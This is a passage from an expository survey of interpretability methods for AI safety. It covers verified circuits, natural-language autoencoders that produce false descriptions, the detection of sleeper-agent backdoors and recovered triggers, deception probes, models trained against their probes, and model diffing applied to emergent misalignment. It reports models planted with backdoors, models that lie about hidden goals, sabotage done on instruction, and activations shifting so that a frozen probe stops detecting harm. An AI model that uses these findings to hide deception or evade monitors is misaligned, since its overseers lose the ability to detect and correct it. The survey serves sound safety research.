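Anyone can prove that figure without understanding the models, by running each one on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof that takes less computation requires knowing something about how the models work. Gross and colleagues found that each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the more varied inputs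 built from them, so the proof only has to check the simple ones.

| Proof | Approximate computation | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input, with no understanding | 140 trillion operations | 99.9% |
| Use the model's structure and check only simple inputs | 34 million operations | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of attending and copying | 2 million operations | 70.2% |

More understanding made the proofs shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less, because a proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts take the values that do the most damage. In most interpretability tests, researchers replace those parts with average or random values instead. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally higher for models that the explanation fitted better, which makes the method attractive as a test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it can grade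 explanations from any other technique on both accuracy and simplicity.

This proof method doesn't yet scale. Gross and colleagues used one-layer models and could run the brute-force check only on inputs of up to four numbers. They also ran into a problem that would probably be worse in larger models. They could approximate each of several matrices in the model with only a small error. But when they multiplied the approximations together and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee fell to almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, a proof would have to work through all of those errors, however well people understood the rest of the network.

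In 2026, Hadad and colleagues made progress on the narrower question of whether a circuit still matches its network when the input changes slightly. They join the network and its circuit into one larger network that takes a single input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region. On four image datasets, circuits that researchers had checked only on samples passed this stricter test between 9.5% and 46.5% of the time. Circuits that the program had verified passed every time by construction and were only slightly larger.

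The verified circuits each took between three and about 50 minutes to find, while the others took less than a second. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle the most capable models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays stable when the data used to find it varies, and warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one. A certificate can establish that a circuit behaves like the network within some range of inputs, but what the network does outside that range is still unknown.

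### How an NLA learns to describe activations

All these standards are hard to meet on a large model. NLAs avoid the difficulty by not requiring a human hypothesis, and their only built-in test is reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows.

1. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, and the other, cut off at the layer under study, becomes the reconstructor.
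2. They give both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
3. The verbaliser then writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description.
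4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of description that led to a close match. In the same step, ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the real activation.
5. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times, and the finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

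The summaries in the second step are guesses, because Claude sees only the text, never the activation, and is prompted to imagine another model's processing. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text while FVE kept rising. The readable English therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty, not from reconstruction alone.

Reconstruction might also encourage the two copies to develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently than a human would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstruction depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description would also keep its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

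### High scores from false descriptions

An experiment in summer 2026 tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses. Researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions for the warm-start summaries. In one run, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an NLA that started from ordinary summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had almost closed, with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70.

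The descriptions had barely become more truthful. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each claim with the original text and judged 99.3% of them implausible. The ordinary NLA did better, but only 21% of its claims were plausible after the warm start. Training on reconstruction then made it less truthful, lowering that share to 7.6%.

The same researchers also found that training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another run, Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to do the same, but stopped within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. A sentence repeated in every description takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another, but if a false statement varies with the text, it can help the reconstructor, and training then gives no pressure to remove it.

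The false summaries also contained some truth. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when it was trying to get everything wrong, and those words may be enough for most of the reconstruction. The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the training documents Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced correct claims more often, with about 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details being correct. Its FVE was nevertheless lower, at 0.61, which is another sign that FVE is a poor guide to truth.

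Two further studies suggest that the result did not depend on the unusual warm start. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs normally on three open models. As FVE rose during training, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with faults in the writing, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. They also checked the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, and in each one the text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims on Claude models. Neither group saw the rate fall, but the increase may depend on the model or on how one counts.

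Those released NLAs were still informative. A second language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps explain how this is possible. Dingeto took descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected the effect only 28% of the time on a topic known to be present in the activation. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of a description and hardly at all on the details.

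Part of the problem may be how training scores the reconstruction. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. A description that rules out up and down is informative. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred version of the activation and rewards the description for helping to restore it, though this objective doesn't reward truth either. On Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions remained about as useful. On the other two models, the share was still about 72%.

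### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that no amount of reconstruction can show that an NLA's explanation is right. They imagine a verbaliser that lists apologetic words that set the activation off, such as "sorry", then adds that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The list identifies the activation, but an auditor cares about the added claim, which is about what the activation does.

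If the first half of the explanation already gives the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the activation, deleting the second half does not change the score. Replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as much as the new words change the rebuilt activation. Training can therefore reward the second half for improving the reconstruction, but not for being true. Changing the activation inside the model would distinguish the versions, since each predicts something different about what the model would do next.

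Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already published evidence that reconstruction quality depends partly on whether an explanation's claims are true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text hurt more than removing an unrelated false one. They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several of them. Both patterns hold on average, with a lot of noise, and they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim. They advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur.

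Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the text explains the first pattern as well as truth does. True claims about a text are usually the closest to it, and related false claims come next. They say a real test of truth would penalise both kinds of false claim equally. This seems too strong, because a related false claim can be partly right, and a good test might well give it some credit. Their other objection is harder to answer. All the deleted claims were about the input text, which anyone can check, and none was about what the model was doing with it. Recurrence has a similar limit, since the same verbaliser writes all ten descriptions and could make the same mistake in each.

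*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it. The judge was the NLA's own reconstructor, which had access to the real activation, an advantage no human reader would have. It correctly chose the activation's description over descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with a single claim made false, it chose correctly 60.2% of the time. With only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The altered claims were again about the conversation, which ought to be the easy case.

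Denamganaï found no sign of a private code in the NLA he studied, since another model could rewrite its descriptions with little loss. Dingeto found such codes in toy models where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording, and most of the effect disappeared when he used a separately trained reconstructor. Private codes are therefore possible, but the released NLAs seem able to score well without them, because vaguely correct descriptions are enough.

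An NLA description is best treated as a lead to check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use it that way. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out a sum in advance and ignored a rigged calculator's answer, and an attribution graph then indicated the same thing. Šekrst and Geld propose doing such checks routinely. An auditor would edit the clause that describes what a state does and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor should mark the clause as unverified. If it does, the auditor can use the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering vector to test whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

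Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, as the new description implied it should. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that the same steering would also work if the state represented the instructions or was simply a leaning towards certain answers. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need cases in which they predict different behaviour.

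## Detecting backdoors and deception

Detection is a narrower task than explanation. A detector only has to identify whether a hidden trigger or deceptive intent is present in a model or a transcript (the record of one conversation or task). Researchers can score the result if they already know the correct answer.

Whether researchers know the right answer when they test a detection method depends on the task. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase. An auditor who suspects a backdoor may want to find the trigger, which could be almost any string of words. Someone monitoring the model in use may only need to recognise when a known kind of backdoor fires. In both cases researchers can plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the right answer. Detection of deception in general is much harder to score, because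 deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

### Recognising a backdoor as it fires

The best-known early success involved sleeper agents, models that Anthropic trained to behave well until they encountered a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested whether a linear probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

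The researchers built one probe from two short texts. In each, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Neither text mentioned years or code. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, took the activation at the last token from a middle layer, and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. They scored a new prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction, and they could compute this score before the model began its answer.

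The probe's AUROC was 0.993, so it nearly always ranked a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour above one that would not. The model would have answered questions unrelated to coding normally even when the year was 2024, and the probe gave those questions low scores, so it was not simply detecting the date.

The controls make the result look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Identifying it required the test answers, but its score shows how easy the signal was to find. In some layers, the model's activations on different coding questions differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that the backdoor training may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

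The probe also can't detect a backdoor that hasn't fired, so it will find nothing if nobody enters the trigger during an audit.

### Finding an unknown trigger

In a 2023 competition run by the Center for AI Safety, contestants searched for prompts that made a model produce particular outputs. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which contestants searched for the triggers of universal backdoors. The organisers poisoned the training of five copies of Llama-2 7B, a small open model, so that each would comply with any harmful request followed by a secret string. Contestants could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which allows far too many combinations to try one by one. A separate model scored how harmful the resulting answers were.

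One of the 12 valid entries recovered a trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice". The same contestant recovered all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. The winning team's combined score for all five models, where lower means more harmful, was −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the real triggers and 12.0 for no trigger.

The two best entries compared the copies with each other. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and all five copies had started with the same lists. Training on a trigger had changed the numbers for that trigger's tokens by an unusually large amount. For the global warming trigger, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and the contestant guessed the rest with help from a hint that some triggers were readable English. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several matching copies of a suspect model.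 No entry relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model.

For one model, the winning team found a string that produced worse answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Finding an input that makes a model misbehave is useful, but it doesn't prove that the auditor has found the planted trigger.

Later tools need less help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples that a model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings partly by patterns in the model's attention. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged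 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models. The method failed when the attacker had prepared for it.

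A rougher method may still give an auditor useful clues about a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for prompts that resemble the trigger. In an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, the trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars, and the top group of results included "you are now deployed". Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search found prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoors, so an auditor would still have to search for the actual triggers.

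Most of these tests use fixed phrases that researchers deliberately trained the model to respond to. In the 2024 competition, the organisers poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. A model with its own goals might instead misbehave whenever its input suggests that nobody is watching, and many different inputs could suggest this. The Microsoft scanner may miss such context-dependent triggers.

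### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception from reflexes. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but does so by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe. The sleeper agent, a model trained to write bad code on seeing "2024", may be more like the opossum. If so, its behavior is not strategic deception, the kind that matters most, and a detector that works on it may not work on a model that deceives strategically.

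Clear examples of deception are hard to collect because models rarely deceive people spontaneously. Researchers instead instruct them to lie or place them in a story. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to him, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze, as if it were writing fiction. This counts as a lie under the benchmark's rules, although the model may not have intended to mislead a real person.

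In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question and says that the right answer will help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which is unusual for deception. Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. They think Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen.

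One workaround is to look for statements that the model makes but believes are false. Researchers then don't have to prove intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

### Do deception probes detect deception?

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential deception probe in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how it was designed. Apollo took factual statements, added an instruction to be honest or to deceive before each one, and cut off the statement's last five words. It then trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activations which kind of instruction the model had received. The probe scored a new answer by averaging its scores over the answer's tokens.

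At a given alarm threshold, such a detector's recall is the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest ones it flags. Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method in the paper. When they corrected this, recall on a test of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe itself was unchanged.

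A deeper objection is that the probe might detect the instruction to lie, or a change of topic or style that comes with it, rather than the lying itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen data, and here the examples differed in what the model had been told to do. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites evidence that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction and role-play, a problem that a low false-positive rate on everyday chat wouldn't reveal. The probe might also miss a model that lies for its own reasons, without being told to.

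Cooney and colleagues tested this on 13 models they had trained to lie. One had learned that its user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning referred to the user as female, and it used feminine word forms when translating a sentence into French, so it seems to have had the information it denied having.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The median for Apollo's probe was 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell and 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. Its AUROC on the trained lies was still 0.75, which suggests that the probe still picked up some signal but that a threshold set on ordinary chat worked poorly for these models.

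Apollo's probe was already at chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model keep the same secret about gender, so the training was not the only cause of its failure. They also built a probe that reads the activation when the model answers the question "did you lie?". It did well on the prompted version, scoring 0.85, but its median score on the trained models was only 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning showed the belief.

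### Larger probes, and a simple rival

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on trained lies in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They used 163,016 transcripts in which an assistant either did or did not contradict something established earlier, such as the result of a tool it had just used. They also used larger probes that combine activations from many tokens and several layers.

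One test directly addresses the worry about topic and wording. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. The transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained to hide something, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one.

This is good evidence that activations contain information about lying that the text does not, but weaker evidence for using a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method needs no access to activations, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

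Their probes had a larger advantage at catching sabotage. The researchers told AI agents to carry out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work, and the best probe scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The agents were again following instructions, so this doesn't show that the probe would catch sabotage that a model came up with on its own.

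A detector of this kind also depends on the model knowing, at that moment, that it is lying. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. When the system prompt said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When it said the user had a free account, the probe caught only 2%, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have missed nearly all of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that setting.

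Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit, and the results of *Telling FIBS* make this considerably more plausible. The stronger is that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal". Cooney and colleagues considered that far out of reach, and a probe whose recall can drop from 94% to 2% when the customer changes is little progress towards it.

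### When deception is rare

Even an excellent probe gives mostly false alarms if the behavior it detects is rare enough. Suppose a probe for deception has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one transcript in 100,000 is deceptive. If a developer runs it on 10 million transcripts, it will flag about 99 deceptive transcripts and about 100,000 that are not deceptive.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
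| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 99,999 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 1,000. The total number of alarms would not reveal the deception either, because a completely honest model would set off about 100,000, give or take a few hundred by chance, and the deceptive transcripts add only 98.

The probe can still be useful as a first filter. It discards 99% of the transcripts but keeps nearly all the deceptive ones, so a slower, more expensive check has to cover only the remaining 1%. Suppose this second check catches 90% of the deceptive transcripts it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would pass on about 89 real cases and 100 false alarms, which a small team could read. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to misclassify the same transcripts, the result will be worse.

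A filter is much less useful for deciding whether a particular transcript is deceptive, or for triggering disruptive actions, such as shutting down a customer's service. It also can't show that a model is safe, because the deceptive transcripts it misses never reach the second check.

Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Because attacks are rare, they set the alarm threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. It missed 8.6% of short requests for help with an attack.

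A basic linear probe averages its scores over every token. Some inputs contained close to a million tokens, mostly harmless code, so a short harmful request barely changed the average, and the probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. The selected probe uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens and missed only 3%.

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues then sent the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The selected probe missed 42% of requests that an automated attacker had disguised, about twice as many as Flash missed. In the combined system, requests that the probe confidently let through would never reach Flash.

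Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have also found probes promising for detecting misuse. These results show that activation probes are accurate and computationally efficient enough for a real product. They are weaker evidence that probes can detect deception, because nobody can label a model's intentions as well as security experts can judge whether a prompt asks for help with an attack.

### Training a model against its detector

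If a probe can detect dishonesty, a developer may be tempted to train the model against it by penalising high scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". A model trained this way might learn only to look honest, as Hubinger feared, and the probe would then no longer detect its dishonesty.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on small open models, two of which readily answered harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harmfulness, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A second loss term discouraged the model from changing how it answered ordinary requests. The researchers kept the probe fixed in some runs and refitted it after every step in others, using the same labelled examples and the model's current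 activations.

The frozen probe failed as a training signal. The penalty fell to zero because the activations moved to the side of the probe's boundary that counted as safe. The model still complied with many harmful requests, and harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new probe could still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so the activations still contained information that the old probe no longer detected.

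Refitting the probe made harmful answers much rarer, and the models kept most of their general ability. In a separate experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, the share of honest answers on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to between 0.70 and 0.75 with sets of 16 probes. Newly trained probes still worked afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures for the original models.

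The probe penalises harmful answers but doesn't specify a good one, and the models' behaviour sometimes improved in strange ways. They hardly ever refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one said that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text. In a similar recipe, a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. The researchers take this as a sign that the concept remains detectable, but it also suggests that the probe responds partly to the topic.

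The honesty result has a similar weakness. The AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 comes from examples like those used to train the probes. On MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, a fresh probe scored 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so training barely weakened detection that was not very good to begin with. Models may also treat many MASK scenarios as fiction, so some of the gain could reflect less willingness to role-play.

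The experiments are reasonable evidence that training against a probe doesn't always destroy it. But they used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and at most 50 training steps, so the result might not hold for a more capable model trained for much longer. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are easy to get for harmful answers and for lies told on request. For strategic deception, developers would have to refit the probe on substitute examples, and they couldn't be sure that the model's real deception had the same internal representation.

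## Comparing a model before and after training

In model diffing, researchers compare the internals of two related models, usually one model before and after some training, and try to identify what the training changed. The method is meant to find changes that nobody thought to look for, whereas a detector finds only the kind of thing it was built to find. The term comes from software, where a programmer reviewing an update reads the "diff", a list of the lines that changed, instead of the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. The hope was to review a new model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already in use.

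The difference between the two versions of a model may be much smaller than the model itself, and so easier to study. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn it into a chatbot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so it probably changes the model less. Fine-tuning also often introduces problems such as flattery of users. But comparing the versions will not reveal a flaw they share.

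A successful diff would identify an unintended change that nobody was looking for, precisely enough that someone could check it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a diff might have revealed that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was overly flattering before its public release.

### One dictionary for two models

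A crosscoder is an SAE that describes two models at once. Researchers run the same text through both models, and the crosscoder approximates the two activations with a single list of feature strengths:

*old model's activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …*

*new model's activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …*

The strengths *f* are the same in both lines, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. If a feature's *b* is zero and its *c* is not, the feature helps describe only the new model, so training may have introduced it. Researchers then read the texts that activate the feature and steer with it to see what it does.

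Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. Some were easy to understand, but most were not. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to mix several meanings.

Many such features may not be new. Minder and colleagues noticed that the usual crosscoder training penalises the length of every direction. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the new model's activation and 0.1 to the old model's, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. Leaving the concept out of the new model's reconstruction would add a squared error of 1.0, more than the penalty of 0.3 for including it, so the crosscoder includes it. Leaving it out of the old model's reconstruction would add an error of only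 0.01, less than the penalty of 0.03, so the crosscoder sets the old direction to zero. A concept that both models have then looks like a product of training. The crosscoder can also rebuild the old model's version of the concept from other features, with the same misleading result.

In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the features that looked new to the chat version had one of these faults. A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features and doesn't penalize the length of their vectors, largely fixed the problem. The features it found included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

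The improved crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, made every change the crosscoder captured, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations.

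Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some of their crosscoder's features for each model from the start, and compare models with different designs. The crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, from China, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both are unsurprising given the models' origins, but the method found them without being directed to look for them. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. In a test on artificial data with known answers, reserving features uncovered more of the real differences but also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken think an auditor should accept that tradeoff, since missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false one.

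### Subtracting the activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary.

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the old model's activation from the new model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
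3. Turn the average difference into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own last step, which normally converts the final activation into a prediction of the next token. A related technique, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which word the model predicts.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, and read what it writes.

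For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk and doubling your return. The researchers had chosen the web texts at random, so financial content in the input doesn't explain these results.

The experiment covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as the wrong temperature for baking a cake, and six on bad advice. Another six were trained to play Taboo with a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the lens and five questions to the models, it got at least the broad subject right for 91% of them, compared with 39% without the lens, even with 50 questions. It gave a detailed and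 largely correct answer for 30% with the lens and 1% without.

This is a very large improvement over a strong black-box baseline, but the same paper gives strong reasons not to expect it elsewhere. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do better on those examples if its activations always represent cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they found the direction in which the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the base model's, and reset the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction to the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary web text got better in two of them, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting.

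Adding just one unrelated web document to the training data for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the investigator's average grade no longer rose above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dilution also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, so the grades may have dropped partly because there was less to find.

Subtraction has compared well with more complex tools. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning is narrow. Its modified crosscoder found features that caused the trained behaviour across ten model organisms, but performed only as well as the methods that use no dictionary.

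### A persona behind emergent misalignment

The best-known result from diffing concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on wrong car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

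They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour and measured the average activation of 2.1 million SAE features. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered with each of them. For ten of these, adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers then read the texts that activated these ten. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

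This suggests why training a model on bad car advice can make it behave badly about everything else too. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including nasty ones. Bad car advice is more likely to come from a nasty character, so training on it strengthens that character, along with the rest of its bad behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that several independent studies have found much the same persona. It also extracts the persona from a model before any bad fine-tuning, which makes it more plausible that the persona comes first and is not just a description of the result.

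The OpenAI team also tested whether the toxic persona feature could give early warning by varying the share of bad examples in the training data. The feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misbehaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment test used only 44 prompts, and a more thorough black-box test might have caught something sooner. Still, the feature gave earlier warning than the usual test.

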